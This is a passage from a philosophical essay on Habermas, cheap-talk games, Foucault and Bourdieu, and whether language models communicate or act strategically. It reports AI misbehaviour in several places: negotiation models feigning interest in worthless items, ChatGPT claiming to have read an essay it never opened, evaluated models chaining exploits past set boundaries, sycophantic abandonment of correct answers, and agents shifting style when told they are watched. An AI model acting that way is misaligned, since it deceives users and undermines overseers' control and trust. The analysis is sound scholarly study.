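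Habermas could answer that the client trusts his own calculation and not the adviser's word. The client treats "high" as he would a barometer reading, and if it misleads him, he has nobody to reproach. Amadae stresses this difference, siding with Habermas and the philosophers John Searle and Paul Grice, who hold that speakers who mean something by their words commit themselves to truthfulness. She objects that game theory reduces meaning to information. The difference is real, but it concerns what a hearer may demand of a speaker, and strategic speakers can still inform each other without that commitment.

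Heath (2001) went further than Johnson in *Communicative Action and Rational Choice*. According to the philosopher John Wright's review of the book, Heath argues that as soon as agents' interests conflict, they benefit from babbling, or using terms inconsistently to give nothing away. Strategic action therefore cannot explain how people communicate, and a theory of society needs another kind of action. According to Carleton University's *Joe Heath*, a profile of his research, adding talk to rational choice theory has proved much harder than theorists expected.

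Some games fit this argument exactly, such as a prisoner's dilemma that Amadae works through. Two people, Sarah and Ralph, gain 50 each if both cooperate and 25 each if both defect, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does. Both can promise to cooperate, but neither has any reason to believe the other's promise, and both defect.

But the argument is too strong as Wright states it. At a bias of 0.1, some information gets through even though interests conflict. Repeated dealings also help. Suppose the client always finds out afterwards what *x* was, and never listens again to an adviser who has misled him. By exaggerating, she gains at most 0.01 today and loses about 0.083 at every later meeting. She then does better by being exactly honest, as long as each meeting has at least an 11% chance of leading to another. This is no longer pure cheap talk, since the client can later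 check what he was told, but much real advice is like that. Heath can still point out that permanent distrust is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, which leads back to Johnson's gap.

Laboratory experiments offer better evidence for Heath. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) note in *Truthful AI Advisors* that people who play Crawford and Sobel's game reveal less information as their interests diverge, as the theory predicts, but often still reveal more than the game's most informative equilibrium allows. Something besides calculation seems to keep them honest, or perhaps they calculate badly. The experiments don't clearly distinguish between these explanations.

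Heath's own explanation is that people acquire a disposition as they grow up to give norms priority over strategic reasons when they decide what to do. He calls acting on this disposition normative action and replaces communicative action with it. Speaking is then one kind of norm-governed behaviour, in which a speaker who asserts something owes reasons for it. Institutions and sanctions keep people accountable, and would do so whatever the structure of speech. According to Vesperoni, an earlier article by Heath had already reversed Habermas's order of explanation. *Can Strategic Reasoning Alone Account for the Formation of Social Norms?* (2005), a reply to the book, says that Heath thinks instrumental reason cannot explain even the successful action of a person acting alone.

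So Heath defends Habermas's claim that strategy isn't enough but gives up the claim that language itself supplies what is missing. If he is right, learning to speak would not give a machine a commitment to honest argument, and it would also need some equivalent of socialisation.

### Agents that start without words

In the 2010s, machine-learning researchers began to run such games with artificial agents. The agents learned by reinforcement, trying out actions and adjusting toward those that earned reward. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) explains that these agents start with random settings and no list of words, and have to develop any code they use by interacting. They can fail to develop one, and *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (2016) notes that cheap-talk games have equilibria with precise language, with vague language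 and with no language.

In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) had pairs of agents divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent knew only its own value for each item. The agents took turns for up to ten rounds and got nothing if they failed to agree. One channel carried proposed divisions, which bound the proposer if the other agent accepted, and a second carried only cheap talk, in strings of arbitrary symbols. Some agents earned only the value of their own items, while "prosocial" pairs earned the sum of both agents' values.

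The selfish agents learned to bargain fairly through binding proposals, but the symbols didn't help them. With only the symbol channel open, selfish pairs achieved 75% of the best possible joint reward, compared with 77% with no channel, and their messages were babbling that mostly repeated a single symbol. Prosocial pairs achieved 99% with symbols. Cao and colleagues concluded that language needs cooperation to emerge, although it improved the prosocial pairs' result only a little, since they had already reached 95% without communicating.

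The experiment compared agents that shared no reward with agents that shared all of it. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a review, describes similar failures among selfish agents in other games. Noukhovitch and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, tested the cases in between by modifying a sender-receiver game so that the two agents could range from partners to partial competitors. With ordinary learning methods, agents communicated in proportion to their shared interest, even when they were partly in competition. They also distinguished communication, which benefits both agents, from manipulation, in which the sender gains at the receiver's expense.

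So Cao and colleagues' conclusion was too strong. Partly shared interests can be enough for agents to learn to communicate, as Crawford and Sobel's model suggests. These agents also support David Lewis's account, since they learned to use informative signals without being given a norm of truthfulness. But their communication was very limited, because no agent could ask another what a symbol meant or demand a reason before accepting it.

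### Agents that arrive speaking English

An earlier experiment, *Deal or No Deal?* (Mike Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), started from 5,808 written negotiations in which pairs of people divided books, hats and balls. The team trained a model to imitate these dialogues, then rewarded it for the value of the items it won. They also had it plan ahead by simulating how a conversation might continue. The imitating model wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. With the further training and planning, the model scored 8.3 out of 10 when negotiating with the imitator, which scored 4.2. Against people it won by only 4.6 to 4.2, and the share of dialogues that ended in a deal fell from 76.5% with the imitator to 57%, because many people preferred to walk away with nothing.

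Some versions of the model also learned to feign interest in items that were worth nothing to them. In one dialogue the model valued only the two hats. It asked for everything except the ball, then "compromised" by conceding four books it didn't want, and got its full 10 points. Mike Lewis and colleagues remark that the people in the training data were generally honest, so a model imitating them would give a deceptive message a low probability, even though the message could earn a high reward. The feint relied on people's practice of asking for what they want, which the model had not created.

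The model also annoyed its human partners by opening messages with "I agree" or "Deal" and then making a counter-offer. The researchers suggest it had learned that such words usually come at the end of a negotiation, and so used them to make acceptance more likely. In Habermas's terms, the model was using the vocabulary of agreement to influence its hearer.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested eight language models as the adviser in such a game. Each model saw a number between 0 and 1, knew its bias, and sent one message to a receiver. The researchers scored how much each message revealed, from 0 for babbling to 1 for full disclosure. At a bias of 0.01, the models averaged 0.96, while the most informative equilibrium scores 0.53. At a bias of 0.12, they averaged 0.82, compared with 0.18 for the equilibrium. These averages exclude one model that often broke the required format. The scores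 were almost the same whether the prompt stressed honesty or told the model to maximise its own payoff.

The models usually reported the number they had seen plus their bias, so a model that saw 0.50 with a bias of 0.12 would report 0.62. A receiver that knows this can subtract 0.12 and recover the true number. A bare "0.62" could be a failed lie, but it could also be a recommendation, in which case it frankly states what the sender wants.

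Some of the models understood the game. When the researchers told the models how many ranges the equilibrium had, the four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, named a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four almost never did. But none of the reasoning models adopted the equilibrium unprompted, and they were better off without it. The receiver was a statistical program the researchers had fitted to each model's messages, so it corrected for any consistent exaggeration. Against this receiver, at a bias of 0.12, a fully revealing sender loses about 0.014 on average, compared with about 0.050 for one that keeps to two ranges.

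Openness was therefore also the profitable choice, and the researchers add that their results don't show what the models would do where vagueness is more profitable. If a trusting receiver took 0.62 at face value, the sender would get what it wanted. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) calls this weakness credulity, meaning that receivers trust a message too much even though they know the sender's incentives. Both that paper and *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) report that language models play more stably when they can talk.

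Agents that already know English don't need to solve David Lewis's puzzle of how signals get their meaning, because people have already solved it. Babbling, in which messages carry no information, is still an equilibrium in theory, but a model that reads "0.62" starts with a good idea of what the writer meant. Codes that swap the meanings of messages would work equally well mathematically, but they never come up. These agents can also lie in the full sense, because their words have meanings that don't depend on the particular game.

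The models' openness could come from imitating people, who also reveal more than the equilibrium predicts, or from post-training that rewards honest answers. All eight models had gone through post-training, so the benchmark results cannot separate these explanations. Shared meaning can also erode once agents start learning from reward. When Mike Lewis and colleagues trained two negotiating models against each other, the models drifted away from human language, so the researchers had to hold one fixed while the other learned, and kept retraining the learner on the human dialogues.

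## The case that power runs through all discourse

The adviser and her client want different investments, but both already know who counts as an adviser and what would make an investment good. Game theorists take such things as given when they write down the players, the messages and the payoffs. The French thinkers Michel Foucault, Pierre Bourdieu and Jean-François Lyotard and the Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe ask how these things were settled, and in whose favour. If they are right, power shapes a conversation before anyone in it decides whether to be honest.

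### Power without a schemer

Foucault wrote histories of prisons, hospitals and the study of sexuality. In an interview collected in *Power/Knowledge* (Foucault, 1980), he says that truth "is produced only by virtue of multiple forms of constraint". Each society has a "régime of truth", which includes the kinds of statement the society accepts as true, its procedures for sorting true from false, and the status of the people who apply them. In modern societies, he adds, a few large institutions such as universities, armies and the media control most of what circulates as true.

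Suppose a psychiatric patient says that he is well and his doctor says that he is ill. The doctor's statement goes into the file as a diagnosis, and the patient's may go in as a symptom. Neither is lying, and the doctor may be right, but even a correct diagnosis can give the doctor the power to lock the patient up. Foucault uses "truth" to mean the rules for separating true from false, together with the power that attaches to whatever passes as true.

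Such power doesn't need anyone to be calculating at the time. Nancy Fraser, an American philosopher who both admires and criticises Foucault, describes his best-known example in *Foucault on Modern Power* (1981). Jeremy Bentham's Panopticon was a design for a prison with a ring of backlit cells around a central tower. Guards in the tower could see every inmate, but the inmates could not tell when anyone was watching. They would therefore learn to watch themselves, and would keep doing so even if the tower were empty.

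A game theorist could reply that the inmate is only estimating his chance of being caught, and that describes his first weeks well enough. Foucault is more interested in what happens later, when the habit has changed what the inmate wants and how he sees himself. A model that starts from fixed payoffs leaves out this change.

The contrast with game theory is only partial. In January 1984, a few months before he died, Foucault described power relations as "strategic games" in which people try to direct each other's conduct (Freyenhagen 2026, *A minimum of domination*). So individuals do act strategically, but nobody needs to have planned the overall pattern that results.

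### The mayor who spoke dialect

In *Language and Symbolic Power*, the sociologist Bourdieu (1991) compares speech to goods in a market. Schools, courts and employers value certain accents, words and phrasing highly, and people who use them well have what he calls linguistic capital. Speakers learn how others will value their speech, and many keep quiet or correct themselves before anyone else can correct them.

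One of his examples is the mayor of Pau, in south-western France, who gave a speech in the local dialect, Béarnais, at a ceremony for a Béarnais poet. The gesture moved the audience. A farmer who spoke the same dialect would have moved nobody, because everyone would have assumed he had no choice. The mayor benefited from the low standing of Béarnais because everyone knew he had also mastered French.

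Bourdieu also objects to Austin's account of speech acts. "I declare this meeting open" opens a meeting only if an institution has authorised the speaker to open it, so Bourdieu locates the force of the words in the institution. Similarly, an official can set a region's border by announcing it if people recognise his authority. Bourdieu holds that all symbolic power rests on such recognition.

Habermas can answer that authority is a claim to rightness, which a hearer can dispute. In his example, a professor asks a seminar participant to fetch some water, and the participant tells him not to treat him like an employee. But some students grow up expecting to talk to professors that way, while others would rather comply. Susen, in *Bourdieusian Reflections on Language*, calls such constraints the conditions of "the real speech situation", in contrast to the ideal one that Habermas once described.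 Hearers still have the right to say no under these conditions, but it is much more useful to some of them than to others.

### Disputes with no common judge

In *The Differend* (1983), Lyotard uses the term "differend" for a conflict that nobody can settle fairly because no single rule of judgment applies to both sides. For example, a worker may believe that her labour is not a thing for sale. A labour court will hear her complaints about pay, hours or breach of contract, but these all treat her labour as something she has sold. To get a hearing, she has to put her grievance in terms that contradict it. Better arguments won't help her, since the two sides disagree about what makes an argument better.

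In *Habermas Confronts the Deconstructionist Challenge*, a review of Habermas's book on his French critics, Angus (1990) suggests a way between the two positions. He argues that common standards emerge as people translate between ways of speaking, so speakers don't have to presuppose them. The history of sexual harassment fits this suggestion. Lyotard was right that people can have an injury they cannot plead, and many women were in that position until American campaigners coined the term in the 1970s and courts later accepted it as naming a legal wrong.

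Mouffe applies a similar suspicion to politics. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), she argues that every consensus is the temporary result of some group's dominance and excludes someone. People who reach agreement "among reasonable citizens" have already decided who is reasonable, and she thinks there is no neutral way to decide that. She wants opponents to treat each other as adversaries who accept each other's right to fight for their views without expecting to agree.

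Plot (2009), in *Communicative Action's Democratic Deficit*, objects that Habermas aims at universal agreement, whereas democracies are governed by provisional majorities that may lose the next election. Plot also cites Fraser's criticism of a public sphere in which participants supposedly ignore status and discuss only matters of common concern. If most people regard a husband's violence as a private matter, for instance, his wife may be free to speak but unable to get the violence discussed publicly.

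Habermas would call such an exclusion a defect by his own standards, because an agreement that leaves out the people it affects lacks legitimate authority. This reply works better against Plot's use of Fraser than against Mouffe, who denies that any discussion, however inclusive, could include everyone.

### Can the critics claim to be right?

In *The Philosophical Discourse of Modernity* (1985), Habermas accused his French critics of performative contradiction, a charge he also used to defend the norms of argument in general. He argued that anyone who condemns reason as a form of domination uses reason to do so. According to Angus, Habermas treated Foucault with more sympathy than most and valued his historical work. But he thought Foucault had combined a history of particular institutions with a hidden theory of how any knowledge arises. If all knowledge is an effect of power, so is Foucault's,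 and readers have no reason to believe him over a prison governor.

The charge is fair against anyone who thinks a claim's origin in power is all there is to say about it. Foucault is usually more careful. A laboratory's strict rules limit what its members may assert, but its results can still be true. In the interview on truth, Foucault avoids the contradiction by offering his conclusions as "suggestions to be further tested and evaluated". In doing so, he also invites readers to judge his claims by reasons, which is what Habermas means by discourse.

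In *Staging a Better Argument*, Mourrain (1989) accuses Habermas himself of arguing strategically. He complains that Habermas arranges the history of modern philosophy so that only his own theory offers a way out, and that he condemns Martin Heidegger and Jacques Derrida on the basis of stylistic resemblances instead of arguing against them. Mourrain may well be right about Habermas's book. But strategic arguing is a fault only if Habermas ought to have argued honestly, so the complaint relies on the standard that Habermas defends.

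### "Why is struggle preferable to submission?"

Fraser puts this question to Foucault, who calls for resistance to domination and says that he studies power as one would study a war. She replies that nobody can learn from a military analysis which side to support, and Foucault declines even to identify the sides because he denies that anybody owns power. If he has set aside all norms, he cannot say what is wrong with a society that makes people docile. If he has set aside only liberal norms, such as rights and limits on rulers, he must be using others, and she can't find them in his writings. She suspects that he relies on ideas of dignity and autonomy that he elsewhere treats as instruments of domination.

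Fraser traces the trouble to the word "power", which Foucault uses for too many things. He uses it both for the rules that determine what counts as a proper scientific claim and for forcing people to give up information about themselves. Such rules make a practice possible by excluding some things, and she points out that Habermas's validity claims do this too. If "power" means this kind of constraint, it is true and harmless to say that power runs through all discourse. The alarming claim, that coercion runs through all discourse, would need evidence case by case.

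Freyenhagen answers that Foucault did state his norm. In the 1984 interview he rejected "the utopia of a perfectly transparent communication" and said that people should play their games of power "with a minimum of domination". Freyenhagen reads him as placing power relations on a scale, according to how far people can resist and how easily they can swap roles. A student is somewhere in the middle, since he can ignore his professor's advice, contest a mark or file a complaint. Foucault's own example of domination is a wife in the eighteenth or nineteenth century, who could deceive her husband or refuse him but could never reverse the arrangement. Freyenhagen adds that a critic can oppose domination as an evil without first describing a good society or giving a philosophical foundation.

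This answers the charge that Foucault had no norm, but not Fraser's demand for a reason to accept that norm. It also brings him closer to Habermas than either man's followers tend to admit, because a relation in which people can resist and change places is one in which a hearer can say no and be heard.

### Agreement that nobody forced

Habermas has his own account of how power can operate without anyone scheming. In systematically distorted communication, people who have deceived themselves agree only because no one raises certain challenges. For example, everyone in a family may agree that the father's decisions are what they all want. Nobody is lying, but the daughter who might object has learned not to notice her objections.

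Habermas modelled the concept on psychoanalysis, in which a patient misunderstands her own words until an analyst helps her interpret them. This exposes him to Foucault's criticism. Fraser reports that Foucault counted psychoanalysis among the techniques of power because it treats the speaker as unable to decipher what she says and makes her depend on a silent authority. A theorist who tells the daughter that her consent isn't real claims the same authority.

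As a safeguard, Habermas holds that the diagnosis stands only if the person diagnosed comes to accept it herself. But her acceptance could be one more effect of the theorist's prestige, and she may have no way of finding out. The critics are right that people often cannot tell, from inside a conversation, whether reasons or power produced an agreement.

Accepting something for reasons still differs from having learned not to object. The daughter's case is troubling only because of this difference, and each of the four critics' complaints depends on some such difference. The critics don't need the rest of Habermas's theory. Mouffe can accept the difference and still reject consensus as a goal, and Lyotard can accept it and doubt that both sides of a dispute always share a standard for reasons.

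Critics can also use the validity claims against powerful speakers. Some AI ethicists have used all three to judge public warnings that an AI more intelligent than people could wipe out humanity. They dispute the truth of the warnings because they consider the idea of an intelligent machine a philosophical confusion. They doubt the sincerity of company heads who issue the warnings while building the technology and lobbying to weaken regulation. And they question the rightness of the warnings because these give the far future priority over people whom existing systems already harm.

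The argument about truth is the weakest of the three, since a system could do great damage by planning and acting well, whatever philosophers decide about its mind. The argument about sincerity is weaker than it seems, because a warning can be profitable and still be sincere and true, as when a locksmith warns of burglars. The ethicists make a stronger argument when they point out that AI companies supply both the hopeful and the frightening stories about AI, which leaves little room for other people's concerns. Foucault or Bourdieu could have made the same observation, but to explain why this is wrong, the ethicists appeal to Habermas's idea of a discussion in which arguments count for more than social position.

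### Whose words a model learns from

By the time text reaches a language model, it has passed several of these filters. Someone had the schooling, time and freedom to write and publish it, and developers chose to keep it in the training data. In post-training, raters follow a company's instructions. If they prefer the polished prose of educated English speakers, the model learns something like the social ranking of ways of speaking that Bourdieu described.

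State control of the media is one such filter, and Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured its effect in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*. They searched CulturaX, a large public collection of training text, for material from media that the Chinese state scripts or curates. They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64%, about 41 times as many as come from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

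The researchers then gave an open model, Llama-2-13b, additional pretraining on state-coordinated text. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the model answered yes before the extra training but called China a democracy afterwards. The researchers give this example in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, and caution that the documents a model sees last influence it most. The experiment therefore shows that such text can shift a model's answers, but it probably overstates the effect of such text when mixed into ordinary training.

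Outsiders can't inspect the training data of commercial models, so Waight and colleagues compared the models' answers to the same questions in two languages. Nine human judges, who did not know which language an answer came from, rated the Chinese one as more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. The researchers also tested 37 countries that each have a dominant language of their own, and found that answers in a country's language tended to be more pro-government, relative to answers in English, where the press was less free. Messing, one of the team, repeated this test on newer models with 38 countries and found a very strong negative correlation (−0.89) between press freedom and pro-government answers.

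The training experiment matters because a correlation between countries can't establish the cause. English-language text also favours certain institutions and leaves things out, so English is not a neutral baseline. The comparison shows that answers shift with the language of the question, but not which answer is closer to the truth.

The researchers have no evidence that governments meant to influence the models. The censors were acting strategically toward their own citizens, and the effect on chatbots was a by-product. So far, Foucault's picture of power without a planner fits that effect better than a sender-receiver game does. It may not fit for long, since Good Authority expects governments to try to shape models deliberately now that so many people use them.

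Much of what censors remove is replies to other people's claims. The remaining text is full of claims that seem to have met no objection, and a model trained on it learns to write as though everyone had agreed with them. The same model may answer differently in English than in Chinese, because more of the objections survive in English. A person who praised a government in Chinese and criticised it in English would eventually have to explain which view she held.

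## Three views of what language models take from human discourse

Whether a language model also owes an explanation when its answers conflict depends on what it learned from its training text. Some philosophers think that a system that can give reasons and respond to them is a speaker in the full sense. Others think that it imitates communication without taking part in it. Some communication researchers set aside the model's inner workings and argue that it behaves like a strategic speaker.

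### From answering a question to having a mind

In his 2018 book *Intelligence and Spirit*, the philosopher Reza Negarestani argues that general intelligence develops only among agents who share a language and hold each other to what they say. An artificial mind would therefore have to belong to such a community. He draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who describes conversation as a game of giving and asking for reasons. A woman who says that a shop closes on Sundays, for example, has committed herself to the claim that it will be closed this Sunday, and her listeners keep track of such commitments.

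In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) make the bolder claim that existing language models are "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agents". Their argument starts with an example in which someone asks the chatbot Claude for the capital of Spain and it answers Madrid. They treat it as a plain observation that Claude understood the question and answered it. They then argue, one step at a time, that correct answers are evidence of knowledge, actions are evidence of intentions, and whatever has intentions has goals.

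The usual reply is that a machine could produce the same words without understanding anything. Cappelen and Dever answer that they are offering evidence of a mind, not a definition of one. If Jones is standing over a corpse holding a knife, the possibility that he is innocent doesn't make him less of a suspect. Strange mistakes don't count for much either, since children make up answers and wander off mid-conversation, and nobody doubts that they have minds.

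Their opening observation is less secure than it looks. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, agree that Claude's sentence about Madrid is meaningful and true, but they explain its meaning by the social conventions of English, without assuming that Claude has a mind or intends anything. If they are right, producing a true sentence is not by itself evidence that Claude is a speaker.

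They discuss a 2025 conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT praised an essay it had not opened. When she asked whether it was reading her work, it replied that it was reading "every word" and quoted lines she had never written. It later promised her a full and honest response, which was also misleading. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad explains that, by Brandom's standard, people who give a reason are bound by how they later repair or withdraw it. ChatGPT's replies had the form of reasons, but nothing in the conversation suggests that ChatGPT was bound by them.

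Cappelen and Dever could fairly reply that people bluff too. But a bluffer is a full speaker, so being a full speaker does not guarantee communicative rationality. A strategic speaker also needs the goals and plans they attribute to models. In a footnote, they say their argument might extend to virtues and vices, but they do not settle which of these a model would have.

Brandom's game leaves the same gap, because a player can keep excellent score without being willing to change her mind. A barrister, for example, keeps careful score of what a witness has committed himself to in the hope of trapping him. Habermas complained that Brandom's hearer is more like an observer keeping score than the person the speaker is addressing. *Jeux dialogiques et processus discursif* (2020) defends Brandom, arguing that Habermas reduces communication to dialogue and overlooks how the game coordinates many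 individual perspectives, but the gap remains even on that reading.

A Habermasian could try to close the gap with Habermas's idea that a culture's shared stock of meanings, which he called "objective mind", can structure an individual brain. In *AI Enters Public Discourse* (2024), the philosopher Paolo Monti points out that developers train language models on the same stock, and he uses this to explain why the models write so much like people. One could then argue that a model formed by the record of human reasoning also takes on the obligations of people who reason. Monti, Negarestani, and Cappelen and Dever do not make this argument, and no one else seems to have defended it in print.

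Even people who want AI systems to follow Habermas treat communicative rationality as something developers would have to build. *Habermasian Alignment* proposes it as an objective. *The Ideal Speech Situation as a Tool for AI Ethical Reflection* lists conditions rooted in language use that an aligned AI would meet, and calls getting an AI to meet them a "nightmarish challenge".

### Speaking without taking part

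Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, concludes that language models perform communication without being communicative agents. Monti starts from Habermas's idea that each validity claim involves a different relation to the lifeworld. A claim to truth relates the speaker to the objective world, a claim to rightness relates her to other people, and a claim to sincerity relates her to her own inner life.

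He argues that a model has none of these relations. Its statements about the world derive statistically from claims people made in its training text. It is not a peer in the social relationships that make a request appropriate or rude. It has no inner states that its remarks about feelings could match. He concludes that its communicative competence is at best derivative, because it depends on claims that other speakers raised.

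Monti adds that communicative agents can reflect on the norms that guide them and revise those norms for reasons, which he thinks models cannot do. He calls models "linguistic machines" because they perform as speakers without being communicative agents. He thinks it would help if models could show the sources behind a statement, since this would give users some of the explanation they are owed, but the exchange would still not be reciprocal.

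In Monti's argument, the part about truth is now the least convincing. An agent that reports that a program works can run the program to check, and the result doesn't come from anyone's earlier testimony. The part about sincerity assumes an answer to the disputed question of whether models have inner states. But Habermas judges sincerity by whether a speaker's conduct fits her words over time, and an agent that acts can pass or fail that test. The part about rightness is stronger. Professors and students know roughly what they may ask of each other, but people have hardly begun to settle what a chatbot may ask of them.

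### Can a chatbot object to its own rules?

As an example of his point about norms, Monti writes that if developers ban certain words, the chatbot cannot use them, contest the ban or revise it. These are separate abilities, and current systems have at least one of them.

Whether a model can use a banned word depends on how the developers enforce the ban. If a separate program deletes the word, the model cannot get it through. A columnist whose editor strikes out a word cannot get it through either, but can still complain. If the ban is only an instruction or a trained habit, the model may break it. In July 2026, models under evaluation at OpenAI went much further. According to Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, they pursued a narrow benchmark goal by chaining together unforeseen exploits, and crossed the boundary set for them before human monitors intervened. But getting round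 a rule is different from contesting it, because a purely strategic agent would also get round a rule that blocked its goal.

Current chatbots can also state objections, and they usually answer competently when a user asks for the best case against one of their own rules. Some developers invite disagreement. Anthropic writes in its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models that Claude may voice objections and refuse tasks as a conscientious objector. Developers also do not rely only on lists of forbidden words. One of the people behind Claude's character, quoted in Daily Nous (2025), wanted Claude to judge when to be caring and how far to respect people's ability to form their own opinions.

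So Monti's premise is false if contesting a rule means producing reasons against it. But the same chatbot will usually write an equally competent defence of the rule on request, so its arguments against the rule do not amount to an objection. A real objection should come up without prompting, stay the same from one conversation to the next, and disappear when someone answers it. Anthropic's tests of Claude 4, which Daily Nous also quotes, found consistent preferences across several kinds of experiment, including one for avoiding work that could contribute to harm. This is evidence of stability but not of criticism, because Anthropic wanted Claude to prefer avoiding harm.

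Monti is right about revision. Arguing with a deployed model does not normally change its weights, and the developers decide whether an objection affects the next version. Many employees cannot rewrite their company's rules either, though they can resign or organise. This part of his premise is about who has power over the rules, and developers could change that without making the model more reflective.

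### Who decides what counts as correct

Fenoglio reaches a conclusion close to Monti's without using Habermas. He relies on Brandom, on Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that words get their meaning from shared practices, and on sociologists who hold that the receiver completes communication. He calls exchanges between people and models asymmetric communication. A model's outputs enter the conversation, but they have no standing unless someone takes them up, and only people judge whether they are correct and answer for the consequences.

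Fenoglio claims that this holds however capable models become. He argues that having standing in a conversation means holding a position in a practice where others can challenge and sanction you. It isn't an ability, so no test of a model's behaviour could establish it. His account is therefore less open to evidence than Monti's, which depends partly on what models can do. He leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position.

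The account works well for ordinary responsibility. When an airline's chatbot promises a refund, the passenger should pursue the airline. It works less well when two companies authorise software agents to trade overnight, because the agents may conclude a sale that binds both companies before any person has read it. Fenoglio can answer that people granted the authority in advance. But then a message can count without a person taking it up, and institutions can decide to what extent a machine's statements are binding.

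Someone can also be barred from a position they are able to fill. English law once prevented most married women from making contracts in their own names, but this was no evidence that they could not understand or keep them. Fenoglio explains who is responsible for a model's words today, but his criterion cannot show what the model has learned from human discourse.

### Domination through vocabulary

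Monti thinks linguistic machines can dominate people without being agents. People work out what they want partly by talking, and the words available to them affect what they conclude. A student thinking of leaving university might learn from a chatbot to describe her doubts as a lack of resilience, or as growing independence. If one company's chatbot tends to give millions of users the same description, it can change how they understand themselves, and arguing with the chatbot will not change the description the company chose.

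Monti calls this linguistic value capture. He adapts the term from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who describes how an institution's simplified version of a value, such as a score, can take over a person's deliberation. Monti counts the result as domination, which Philip Pettit defines as the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in choices that another person is in a position to make. The companies and governments that control the models have this capacity.

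This argument is in tension with research Monti also cites, which shows that the values models express are erratic and vary with context. A vocabulary that keeps changing is unlikely to capture anybody. Monti replies that erratic behaviour makes the influence more arbitrary, but by "arbitrary" power Pettit means power that does not have to follow the interests of the people it affects, not randomness. The worry is more convincing where someone can deliberately fix the vocabulary, and the effect of Chinese state media on chatbots' answers suggests that governments could.

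### A hundred debates about consciousness

In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) argue that models adapt how they speak to their apparent audience, as strategic speakers do, whether or not the models intend anything. They call this "functional strategic action" and leave open what goes on inside a model.

The researchers ran 100 debates on whether artificial intelligence has consciousness. In each, four agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 exchanged 40 messages over ten rounds. The researchers changed only what the agents read about who was watching, using each of five descriptions in 20 debates. They measured lexical variety by dividing the number of different words by the total number of words, and calculated how much this ratio rose between the first round and the last.

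| What the agents were told | Average rise in lexical variety | Average message length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers are monitoring and evaluating you | 24.9% | 1,205 |
| You are being monitored and evaluated (no institution named) | 24.2% | 1,208 |
| An AI auditing system is monitoring you, with no humans | 22.2% | 1,201 |
| Nobody is monitoring you, and you are isolated | 20.6% | 1,198 |
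| University researchers are your audience, but nobody is monitoring you | 17.7% | 1,239 |

The descriptions had a narrowly significant overall effect on lexical variety (*p* = .031). If they made no difference, variation this large would still occur about three times in a hundred. After correction for the ten possible pairs of the five descriptions, the only significant difference was between agents monitored by university researchers and agents with an academic audience that did not monitor them (*p* = .034). The difference between monitored and isolated agents, the comparison most relevant to the paper's title, was not significant.

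The effect on message length was much clearer statistically (*p* < .001), but the longest messages, from agents with an academic audience, were only about 3% longer than the others. Those agents' lexical variety also rose least. Longer texts repeat more words, so length may explain some of the difference in variety, though probably not all of it.

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo also conclude that models respond more strongly to human observers than to an AI auditor. But the results for the AI auditor did not differ significantly from those for any other condition, and the paper describes the auditor condition inconsistently, in one place as a reworded statement that nobody is watching. They report a repeat of the other four conditions in which three averages matched the originals to the first decimal place. With 20 debates per condition and this much variation between debates, averages from independent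 runs would typically differ by a point or two, so the match is puzzling and adds little support.

### Does a change of register show strategy?

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo found that monitored agents used more numbered lists and headings, while isolated ones wrote more flowing prose, with arguments of about the same quality. They count this effect, if it is real, as strategic because the form changed with the social setting while the content did not.

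That definition is too broad. A doctor who explains a diagnosis in plain words to a patient and in technical terms to a colleague changes her register but not the content, so that both will understand her. Habermas would call that communicative action. Strategic action requires the speaker to pursue an end by influencing the hearer, and these agents had no stake in what the observers thought. They may have written more formally simply because people do so when someone is evaluating them, and the training text reflects this. The researchers leave the cause open.

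A better test would check whether an agent changes what it says when doing so benefits it. The negotiating models that learned to feign interest in worthless items come closer to passing this test, because their training rewarded them for what they gained by feigning.

Flattery is also much better evidence of "functional strategic action" than formal features such as longer words or tidier lists. Stone and Stojnić cite research showing that chatbots praise work more when the user is invested in it, and often abandon correct answers when a user challenges them. They trace this to post-training, since raters often prefer an answer that supports a mistaken user. If they are right, training has selected a way of speaking for its effect on hearers. This is a problem for the view that models answer to reasons, because a model that gives up a correct answer to please a user can look exactly like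 one that changes its answer because of a better argument.

### Where the three views divide

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace disputes about models to older disagreements about language and cognition, so experiments can settle only some of them. The factual questions are these:

- Does a model withdraw a claim because someone has given it a good reason, or because the user seems displeased?
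- Do its objections to its own rules persist across conversations, and does it drop them when someone answers them?
- Does an agent's later conduct match what it said about its plans?
- Does an agent speak differently when doing so would help it reach a goal?
- If a model is honest, did it learn this from human text or from post-training?

Other questions would remain even if researchers knew everything about how models behave:

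- When a model writes that Paris is the capital of France, has it said something? Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, treats the answer as relative to the framework one adopts.
- Is taking part in discourse an ability, as Cappelen and Dever's argument suggests, or a position that other participants grant, as Fenoglio holds?
- Can a speaker contest a norm that it has no power to change?
- Does sincerity require inner states, or is it enough that conduct fits words?
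- Does strategic action require an end that the agent itself pursues, or is it enough that training kept whatever worked on hearers?

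## Must one judge a speaker's reasons to understand an utterance?

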